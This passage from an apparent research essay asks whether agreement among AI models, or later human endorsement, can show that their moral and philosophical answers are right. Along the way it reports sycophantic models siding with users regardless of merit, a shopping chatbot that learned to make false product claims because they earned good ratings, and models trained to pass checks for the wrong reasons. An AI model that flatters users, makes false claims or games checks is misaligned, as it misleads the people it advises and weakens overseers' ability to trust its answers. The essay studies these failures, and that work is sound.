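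Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on harder questions. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for shared errors, which is that strong models have stopped making easy mistakes, so their remaining "errors" may fall on misleading questions or ones with a faulty answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. The errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

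In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, compared with 5.79 for human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

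People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on similar tasks and found that they were still worth only about two votes. It also found that swapping one or two members of a panel could make the panel both more accurate and more independent.

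Stronger models therefore seemed to err more alike, at least on multiple-choice questions and among models that are now old. This matters less for questions with checkable answers, because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If the better model errs on 2% of questions, both can be wrong on at most 2%, but nobody knows the corresponding limit for philosophy.

Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using two methods to infer from a model's internal activity which claims it accepts. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A very different model can still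 be a poor check on the first if it makes more mistakes.

### Sameness on open-ended and moral questions

Philosophical questions are rarely multiple choice, so similarity in open-ended writing may be more relevant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. Answers from different models typically scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on a scale of similarity in meaning. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

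*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that this evidence is weak. Jiang and colleagues compared similarity scores for answers to the same request with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be dissimilar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and nobody had measured how varied human answers would be. Still, 80.5% of the metaphors they collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river.

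Models also tend to agree about morality. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with each other on moral verdicts 91% of the time, compared with 88% for human annotators, but they relied on different moral grounds from the humans. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 real-life dilemmas. The values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while people varied a great deal. These correlations may overstate the agreement on particular cases, since two models can favour honesty equally often but in different dilemmas.

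*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies differ systematically in how much weight they give to considerations such as loyalty. It also reports that more capable models from every major company moved further from average American opinion. So companies' training choices seem to affect models' moral views. If models from all these companies still agreed on a disputed question, that would be somewhat stronger evidence for their answer than agreement between models from one company.

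### Common causes

None of these studies shows exactly why models make the same mistakes. Likely reasons include overlapping collections of web text, similar architectures, the shared task of predicting the next word, and similar post-training methods (*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026).

Shared training text is an especially plausible explanation for agreement between models on philosophy. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), researchers asked a language model to answer as various physicists or philosophers of science, each described only by a few details such as field and career stage. Its average responses to 30 philosophical statements closely matched those of real physicists and philosophers. If a model can reproduce a profession's opinions this well, several models may agree because they have all learned what philosophers tend to think, whether or not the philosophers are right.

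Post-training could have a similar effect. Several companies may reward models for sounding balanced, kind and uncontroversial, which would favour some moral answers over others. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, and that this trend was especially strong in models trained to follow instructions. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

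Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the similarity they found between models, though companies don't reveal enough about their training data for outsiders to check. If a model's answers about totalism come from training on another model's answers, its agreement adds no evidence, just as a follower's agreement with Goldman's guru adds none.

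### Counting shared errors without an answer key

Nobody can calculate how correlated models' errors are on philosophical questions, because nobody can check the answers. The answers alone don't reveal the correlation either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without outside information or extra assumptions, judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Such an error causes no disagreement, so the scores look the same as they would if every judge were right.

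Contradictions are a partial exception. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. The test proves that they share at least 6 errors, but it can't detect the other 4.

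People could also run this test on philosophical questions, but like other consistency checks, it would miss a false theory that both models applied carefully. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the test finds the least in models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the models people would most want to use.

### Ruling out other explanations of agreement

Schupbach suggests that it is better to ask whether each new source rules out a rival explanation than whether the sources are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first thought this might be peculiar to one plant's pollen, but other pollens moved as well. So did powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a life force as the cause. Perrin later used such experiments to argue that invisible movements within the liquid were pushing the particles.

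These experiments were far from independent, since most used similar containers and methods, and a flaw in one would probably have affected others. According to Schupbach, they were valuable because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. A new source adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that it will agree and a rival explanation predicts that it won't.

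By this standard, a tenth model with much the same training as the first nine adds little, even if a different company built it. The following sources would be more useful:

| Other explanation of the agreement | A source that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The training text favours the answer | A model whose training text never mentions the doctrine |
| Post-training rewarded the answer | A model without post-training, or one trained with raters who hold the opposite view |
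| One model learned from another | A model trained only on text from before language models were common |
| The wording of the question suggests the answer | The same question, worded to suggest the opposite |
| The models all favour simple theories | Models whose reasoning rules give simplicity little weight |

*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) raises a difficulty for this approach. Molecules push pollen grains around, so their existence can explain the motion Brown saw. But if several computer simulations predict that a treatment will wipe out a disease, the treatment's effectiveness can't by itself explain the predictions. The explanation must add that the simulations are good enough to detect it. Similarly, the truth of totalism can't by itself explain why ten AIs endorse it. The explanation must assume both that totalism is true and that the AIs can detect this, which is what people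 hoped the agreement would show.

Harris uses two imaginary murder investigations to show when agreement is useful evidence. In one, Room B, either everybody witnessed the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once the first person names a suspect, questioning the others adds no evidence. Similarly, when models have learned the same view from the same books, their agreement adds little evidence for it.

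Exactly one person in Room A witnessed the murder, and the investigator doesn't know who. If everybody names the same suspect without colluding, the witness must have named that suspect too. Harris argues that this agreement is good evidence even though most of them are guessing.

Room A may be the best model for Bentham's Bulldog's proposal. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one of five sets of reasoning rules gives right answers about morality, but doesn't know which. If AIs following all five sets give the same answer, she should be at least 80% confident in it. This holds even if their errors aren't independent. But the AIs may seldom agree on the questions people most want answered. Full Weight and Discount, for example, disagree about the repugnant conclusion.

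### When varied evidence counts for less

Philosophers of science have found exceptions to the idea that varied evidence is better. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a hypothesis can get more support from one unreliable instrument than from several independent ones. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives answers at random.

Suppose there are five theories, each equally likely to be true, and an adviser has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise its answers have nothing to do with the truth. If it endorses totalism, the probability of totalism rises from 20% to 36%. The effect of more evidence depends on what unreliable advisers do:

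| Evidence | Unreliable advisers guess afresh each time | Unreliable advisers each have a fixed view |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser endorses totalism once | 36% | 36% |
| The same adviser endorses it twice | 64% | 36% |
| Two separate advisers each endorse it once | 56% | 56% |

An adviser that guesses at random each time would seldom give the same answer twice, so one that does is probably reliable. A repeated answer from one adviser can therefore be more informative than a second adviser's opinion. Claveau (2013) showed that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Even then, greater independence between sources doesn't always strengthen the support for a claim, and in later work Claveau concludes that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference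 for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, likewise find that the value of agreement depends on how we assume unreliable sources err.

The last column is probably closer to how AI philosophers would fail, since a model with a false moral premise will tend to repeat its mistake. That column also assumes that the advisers formed their fixed views separately. If both are reliable or unreliable together and took their views from the same text, a second endorsement would leave the probability at 36%.

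### Withholding a doctrine

Developers could make agreement more informative by keeping a doctrine out of a model's training text, as in the test proposed for Newcomb's problem. For totalism, they would remove the writings of Parfit and other philosophers who discuss it, train the model on everything else, and ask it how to compare populations. If the model worked out totalism on its own and defended it against objections, its agreement with other models couldn't be due to having read the standard arguments.

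Removing a doctrine completely from the training data would be hard. Economists routinely add up costs and benefits across people, and a model could get from there to totalism without much philosophical insight. Retraining a leading model for one question would be expensive. A small model might be too weak to find totalism even if it is true, so its failure to do so may be poor evidence against the doctrine.

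Researchers could estimate how strongly a rediscovery supports a theory by first testing models on scientific theories. They might remove the modern theory of combustion from one model's training text and phlogiston, the false theory it replaced, from another's. After doing this for many true and false theories, they could count how often models rediscovered each kind. If models rediscovered 60% of the true theories and 10% of the false ones, a rediscovery would raise confidence in a theory from 50% to about 86%. Applying this figure to moral theories would still require a reason to think the rates are similar in philosophy.

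Withholding a doctrine from training also rules out only one kind of explanation for why models agree on it. Models might keep reinventing totalism because it is simple, or because they learned from ordinary human writing that more of a good thing is better. Developers would also need to vary the reasoning rules, and perhaps train some models mainly on writing from cultures with different moral traditions.

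### Combining different checks

Schupbach's question also applies when an answer passes several different checks. An AI might have an excellent record in science, give a valid argument for totalism, answer related questions consistently and agree with other models. Someone could think that four such different kinds of evidence must together make a strong case.

But none of the four checks rules out the possibility that the AI is wrong because its reasoning rules give too little weight to intuitions about particular cases. Its scientific record may not depend on those intuitions, and its argument can be valid and its answers consistent even if it underweights them. Other models that discount the same intuitions will agree with it.

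Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong through carelessness and a 25% chance of being wrong because of a false moral premise. Right answers and answers based on the false premise always pass the checks. Careless answers pass each check 30% of the time, independently. Passing one check raises confidence that the answer is right to 61%, and passing all four raises it to 66%. More checks of this kind can't raise it above 67%. Adding one check that caught half of the answers based on the false premise would raise it to about 80%.

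Different kinds of evidence can support each other. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann consider two ways to strengthen the case for a result from an unreliable instrument: calibrating the instrument and finding theoretical support for its reliability. An AI's score on answerable questions is like a calibration. A good explanation of how the AI forms moral judgements would be more like theoretical support, and could show whether the calibration is relevant. Having both would be much better than having another such score.

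### What disagreement shows

If a question has a right answer and two AIs disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Shared training makes models more likely to agree, so a disagreement between similarly trained models deserves attention.

A majority vote isn't always a good way to resolve disagreement between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, but anyone relying on the majority answer would often have missed a right answer from another model.

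Disagreement can also help people find out where an answer comes from. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, discuss the value of finding that a model's result is not robust. In a biological example that Schupbach mentions, early electron microscope pictures of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which scientists called mesosomes. These appeared with some methods of preparing the sample but not others, so scientists concluded that the preparation was creating them.

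Developers could train two models that differ in only one respect, such as which raters judged their answers, and compare their philosophical views. If one model accepted the repugnant conclusion and the other rejected it, the raters would have caused the difference. People could then ask whether either group had good reasons for its preferences, though the comparison alone wouldn't show which model was right.

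## Human approval after time to reflect

People who disagree with an AI sometimes come to agree with it after looking into the matter. When physicists were marking *TheoPhysEval*, they at first counted several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong because the answers differed from solutions supplied by human experts. The physicists then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case where the experts found such an error, Astra's answer was correct.

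This case shows later endorsement at its best, because the experts could repeat the calculation. Astra's answer gave them a reason to look again but couldn't change what the equations implied, and the second calculation might have shown that the AI was wrong.

Even so, the procedure could have missed errors that the experts shared with Astra, because they had much less reason to re-examine a solution that agreed with Astra's. Some of the experts had also originally used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared error a little more likely. Faulty answer keys are probably not rare, since *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in physics.

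Moral questions have no obvious equivalent of checking a calculation by repeating it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people a dilemma about someone who agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for each side. The advice to sell online included a prediction that the uncle would probably understand.

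The seller can find out later whether breaking the promise hurt the person they made it to. If it did, the seller will know that the advice relied on a false prediction. But even if that person doesn't mind, someone who thinks that promises bind us whatever the consequences will still say that the seller did wrong. To decide whether it was wrong, the seller can only consult their own moral judgement again, and the advice may have changed it.

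### The case for waiting

There are still good reasons to wait before judging advice. Someone who asks an AI during a quarrel whether to cut off a friend may see things differently a week later, and may notice that their account was one-sided. People also learn from living with a decision. If an AI advises a woman to move her father into a care home, after a year she will know much more about what this means for both of them than she could have learned from any description.

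History offers some support too. Nearly everyone now approves of the abolition of slavery and of votes for women, including in countries where most powerful people once opposed them. People don't come to endorse every policy they live with, and if they did, their endorsement would be worthless as evidence. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. Laws that let American states sterilize people against their will had wide support a century ago and have very little now.

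### How often people endorse bad advice

Suppose half of the advice people receive is right, and that after reflection they endorse 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, and regret the rest. Endorsement then raises the chance that a piece of advice is right from 50% to only about 53%. Regret would be more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 33%.

People might endorse this much wrong advice because the advice changes them before they judge it. In one of Landes and colleagues' experiments, 490 people answered a moral dilemma on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI, read its advice and answered again. Among those whose AI had been sensible in the chat, advice to be generous (such as keeping a promise to an uncle) moved answers about 6 points in that direction, while advice to put oneself first moved them about 18 points the other way.

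Some participants had earlier chatted with a version of the AI that gave absurd advice, such as dealing with idle teammates through interpretive dance and potted plants. They rated this AI as much less trustworthy, but there was no significant difference in how much its advice on the dilemma moved them.

In another experiment, with 663 people, a recommendation followed by sensible reasons was no more persuasive than one followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Only ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with moral advice if it seems good enough.

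These people answered again soon after reading the advice, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. It may last for months. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. The AI in that study was presumably moving people towards the truth, but a lasting change in the wrong direction would also affect how people later judged the advice.

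We can estimate how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose people who reflect independently endorse 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, while the adviser wins over others so completely that they endorse whatever it recommended.

| Share of people won over | Right advice endorsed | Wrong advice endorsed | Confidence after endorsement, from 50% | Confidence after regret, from 50% |
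|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 66% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 54% | 12.5% |

The more persuasive an adviser is, the less people's later endorsement shows that its advice was good. Regret also becomes rarer, but it stays just as informative because only people who still judge independently feel it. Anyone who relies on later endorsement should therefore pay special attention to the few people who regret following the advice.

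People who regret following an AI's advice may be hard to find because they may have stopped using it. If 600 of 1,000 people are glad they followed the advice and 400 regret it, a survey of all 1,000 would find 60% approval. If 300 of the 400 have stopped using the AI, a survey of its remaining users would find 86%.

This problem is more extreme in population ethics. Suppose an AI persuades a society to accept totalism and fill other star systems with people whose lives are barely worth living. Centuries later, nearly everyone alive would owe their existence to that decision, and many would probably be glad of it. But if the AI had recommended a critical-level theory instead, a smaller and happier population would be glad of that. Each policy would create its own supporters, so their approval would be very little evidence that the policy was right.

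Even without new people, a society tends to approve of the values that shaped it, because its members learned them from parents, schools and laws. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called American slavery "a positive good". Many white Southerners agreed after generations of living with it, while enslaved people, who had the most reason to object, had no say.

Today's near-universal approval of abolition is weaker evidence than it looks, because people would probably approve of slavery if its defenders had won and taught their children to approve of it. Approval from people who at first opposed a reform and lost something by it is better evidence, because their upbringing favoured the other side and so can't explain why they changed their minds.

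AI advisers could shape a society's values much faster than schools do. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It also suggests that a chatbot might pick up its users' moral leanings and strengthen them through its advice. If so, even people who had never asked the AI about a question might judge its answer by values it had helped spread.

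### What people like in an adviser

Most available evidence concerns what people think of advice soon after they get it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They thought the AI's advice was slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

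This shows that people liked the AI's advice at least as much as an expert's, but they may have liked it partly for its style. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the way the evaluations were written.

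People also tend to like advice that takes their side. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, whatever the merits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to have behaved badly. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

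The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined a dispute in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
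| How far participants thought they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |

Participants in both experiments also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Their views probably changed partly because its replies mentioned the other person less often, so participants had less occasion to consider that person's perspective.

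In the imagined disputes, Reddit users who had never seen the AI's reply had judged the participant wrong. Their judgment provides an independent standard, though a forum's majority can be mistaken. Nobody outside the conversation judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may well have been right. Both groups rated the advice straight away, so some participants may have changed their minds the next day.

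Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

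They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have taken on false beliefs. Approval was well below average only when users seemed to have made value judgements or acted in ways that weren't true to their own values.

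That last result is partly built in, because the researchers often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret. The regrets are still informative. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". They could compare the message with how they would have put it, and many had seen how the other person reacted. But most users who had acted on false beliefs, such as that someone was conspiring against them, still held those beliefs, and may have interpreted whatever happened next in light of them.

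Sharma and colleagues found no clear cases, in their main sample, of the AI distorting a user's value judgements. They caution that people can take years to notice such a change and may never mention it to the AI. This is the kind of influence that matters most for philosophical advice. Later approval is poor at detecting it, because someone who has adopted the adviser's values will use them to judge the advice.

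### Ratings before and after the facts come in

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people judge advice better in hindsight. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on ratings given right after a conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. Language models gave the ratings during training, but the researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people.

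Each person had a requirement to meet, such as buying a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had which features. They decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot. Those who bought one then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
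|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a purchase that failed the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. At first people rated the two chatbots about equally, although one gave much worse advice because false claims about products had earned it good ratings during training. Once people knew the outcome, their ratings clearly favoured the better chatbot, so later endorsement works well for shopping.

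Approval after reflection works in the chatbot example because the buyer learns a fact that the chatbot can't alter, and because the researchers fixed her requirement in advance. A salesman might persuade a buyer that picture resolution hardly matters. She would then have no regrets about a television without 8K, and it would be hard to say whether he had misled her or taught her something. Moral advice is more like the salesman's advice than the chatbot's, because it often concerns what people should want.

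The method might still improve moral advice that depends on predictions. In Liang and colleagues' work, the model that simulated outcomes couldn't see what the chatbot had told the user, so the chatbot gained nothing by making a product sound better than it was. Someone considering an AI's case for totalism could similarly look at a forecast of life in a vast population from a model that had never seen that case. This would expose rosy promises about life there, though it wouldn't settle whether such a world would be better than one with fewer, happier people.

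### When approval is part of the standard

For some questions, approval may be more than a sign that an answer is right. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs should do philosophy in the way people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.

He thinks of much philosophy as extending concepts to cases that people didn't have in mind when they formed those concepts. For example, people know fairly well how to treat their neighbours but may be unsure whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. A similar problem arises in machine learning when a model has to handle examples unlike its training data.

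Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral practices to new cases. People might still care a great deal which way an AI chooses, because one way is, in some sense, theirs. They may not be able to describe that way, and it may depend on complicated accidents of human psychology. He therefore calls the philosophy he wants from AIs "human-like" instead of "correct", while leaving open that it might be both.

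If he is right about ethics, endorsement on reflection is much closer to the standard for what is right than to a proxy for it. Colour is a useful comparison. Something is red, roughly, if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Looking at a thing is therefore an excellent way to find out its colour, unless it is under a red lamp. If moral rightness is similar, asking people is an excellent way to find out what is right, as long as they reflect under good conditions.

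Suppose right advice is defined as advice that people would endorse after good reflection. Suppose also that some people reflect well and the rest endorse whatever the AI recommends. Everyone then endorses right advice, but those who reflect badly also endorse wrong advice. If 20% of people reflect well, one person's endorsement raises confidence that the advice is right from 50% to only 56%. If 90% do, it raises it to 91%. So even on this view, people need evidence about how well they are reflecting before they can rely on their own approval.

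An AI could easily interfere with that reflection. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to avoid manipulating people and has to decide whether some way of dealing with them counts as manipulation. It could ask them, but it might foresee that their answer would depend on how it described the situation. The situation might also be too complicated for them to understand, or there might be no time to ask. The AI would then have to work out by itself what people would endorse. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to do this, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. People couldn't settle that worry by checking whether they approved of the results, since their approval might be a product of how the AI described the situation.

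Carlsmith doesn't treat moral consensus as ground truth. He points out that people can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but that whether it has settled on the right answer is a different question. Opinion can settle through propaganda or fatigue as well as through good reflection.

He also thinks that many philosophical mistakes are survivable, since people make them all the time and carry on. He is more concerned about permanent mistakes, and gives decisions about settling space as an example. This matters for later endorsement because regret is useful only while people can still act on it, which they couldn't do after filling other star systems. A society that tried out an AI's moral advice on a small scale, and kept the ability to stop, could learn from its regrets even if its approval was nearly worthless.

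### What counts as good reflection, and whose counts

Some conditions for good reflection seem uncontroversial. People should have accurate information and enough time, they should hear the strongest objections, and nobody should deceive or threaten them. Outsiders can check whether most of these conditions hold.

Other choices about how to reflect are more controversial. Someone thinking about the repugnant conclusion might read vivid accounts of lives barely worth living, or might avoid them because they stir up emotions that interfere with clear thinking. This choice resembles the one between Full Weight and Discount, two rule sets that treat intuitions about particular cases differently. We can't easily choose between ways of reflecting by asking which one people would endorse on reflection, because each might lead people to endorse it. People who had read the accounts might say that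 nobody can judge such a life without imagining it, and people who had avoided them might be glad they had kept a clear head.

Experiments could at least show how much these choices matter. Carlsmith suggests letting AIs reflect on their values under controlled conditions and observing which values they end up with. Researchers could similarly assign groups of people at random to reflect in different ways. If all the groups reached much the same view, the choices would matter less. If they didn't, "what people would endorse on reflection" might not have a single answer.

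People may also reach different views even when they all reflect well. Carlsmith accepts this and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow with the question of whose goals it should serve. He doesn't try to settle either.

An AI system's answers can depend on whose judgment it learns from. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learns from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The program needs one definite verdict for each case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. At best, it predicts what the ethicist who trained it would say. If an equally thoughtful colleague trained it instead, it might give different advice, and each ethicist would endorse her own version.

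This is less of a problem when a person asks an AI to help them work out their own values. On Carlsmith's account, a totalist and a critical-level theorist can both be well advised if each receives advice they would endorse after ideal reflection. But a society that has to decide how many people to create can't follow both views. Its decision also affects many who can't endorse anything, including animals and people who don't yet exist.

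### Protecting the judges from the advice

Researchers can make later endorsement more informative by limiting how much the advice influences the people who judge it. The simplest precaution is to record people's views first, as Landes and colleagues did. Before consulting an AI about whether to give up her job to care for her father, a woman could write down what would make her regret the decision. If she later approves of the advice although most of those things have happened, she should ask why her standards have changed. She may have a good reason, such as having learned what matters to her, but she would at least know that they had changed.

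Reviewers who never saw the AI's advice can provide a second opinion, as the Reddit users did in Cheng and colleagues' study. They would receive only the facts and the options. If they usually chose what the AI had recommended, its persuasiveness couldn't be the reason. But they may also disagree with very good advice because they haven't heard the reasons for it. Someone who has never heard Parfit's argument will probably reject the repugnant conclusion without knowing that this means rejecting a plausible premise too. So when these reviewers disagree with people who have heard the AI's reasons, the advice may have misled those people or taught them something.

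As a compromise, reviewers could study the best objections to the AI's answer, perhaps write down their own view, and only then read the AI's argument. Researchers could test whether the order matters by having half of the reviewers read the AI's argument first. If 70% endorsed the answer when they read the AI's argument first and 40% did when they read it last, much of the endorsement would depend on the order. If about 60% endorsed it either way, the order would be a much less plausible explanation for their endorsement.

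A stronger test would give people opposite advice at random. Imagine 200 people who have no firm view about population ethics. An AI makes the best case it can for totalism to half of them and for a critical-level theory to the other half, and a year later researchers ask what they think. Suppose 85 of the first hundred endorse totalism and 80 of the second hundred endorse the critical-level theory. The two theories conflict, so at least one group received wrong advice. If we pick anyone who endorses the advice they received, the probability that it was right is at most

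85 / (85 + 80) ≈ 52%.

We can tell, without knowing which theory is right, that people's endorsement of this adviser on this question gives us almost no reason to trust it.

If only 30 of the second hundred endorsed the critical-level theory and most of the others accepted totalism on their own, the advice couldn't explain most of totalism's support. Someone who endorsed their advice would have a 74% chance of having received the right advice if totalism is true, but only a 26% chance if the critical-level theory is true, because in that case something other than the advice would have led most people to the wrong theory.

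## What happens when models are trained to pass the checks

The checks, including experiments with opposite advice, are most informative about an AI that nobody has trained to pass them. Developers can't reward right answers to uncheckable questions, so they will be tempted to reward answers that pass a check. *Optimization pressure* is training or selection that favours whatever scores well on a measure. It can produce better answers, but it can also produce answers that pass for some other reason.

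### Rewarding good moral arguments

In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, and describe the results in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. The experiment had four steps:

1. A larger model found 185 moral dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logic. A logic solver then tested whether someone could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.
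2. The small model argued each dilemma from five standpoints: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight answers for each combination.
3. The same model compared every pair of those eight answers twice, once in each order, and chose the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the kinds of answer that had won.

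The solver could confirm that two duties conflicted but couldn't show which one mattered more, so what the model learned depended on its own opinion of the arguments. That opinion matched human raters' 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after, on pairs of human-written arguments that the model could decide both times. However, the model left 47.3% of all pairs undecided after training, up from 33.5%, mostly because its choice depended on the order of the arguments.

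The researchers then gave the model tests that were not used in its training. They also showed the untrained model four well-chosen examples of good answers, with different examples for different tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options were in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
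| Disputes in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Fables for which the model chose the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable result |

Training made the model more decisive. It wrote "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "although" less often, and the share of its advice that was hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. These changes were similar under all five ethical frameworks, so the model seems to have learned a way of speaking instead of a moral doctrine. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the premise that is easiest to find, which is whatever the user has just said.

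Measuring how often a model sides with the narrator also tests its consistency. The model is given the same dispute as told by each side, and it contradicts itself if it supports the narrator both times. Training halved the failures on the check that reorders the options but hardly affected the failures on this one. Someone who had only reordered the options would have thought the model's moral judgement was improving.

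The evidence that the model's judgement got worse is weaker. Its score on the fable test fell by about three percentage points, and the test accepts only one moral for each fable, though a reader could often defend another. When a larger AI judge rated the replies, the untrained model's rate of accepting the user's framing was 54.3%, not 5.2%, though training still increased it. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and a leading model might respond differently. The four examples reduced both reversals and siding with the narrator more than training on arguments did, but they also made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing.

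### Why high scores contain errors

Any imperfect check will overrate some answers. Write an answer's score as

score = quality + error,

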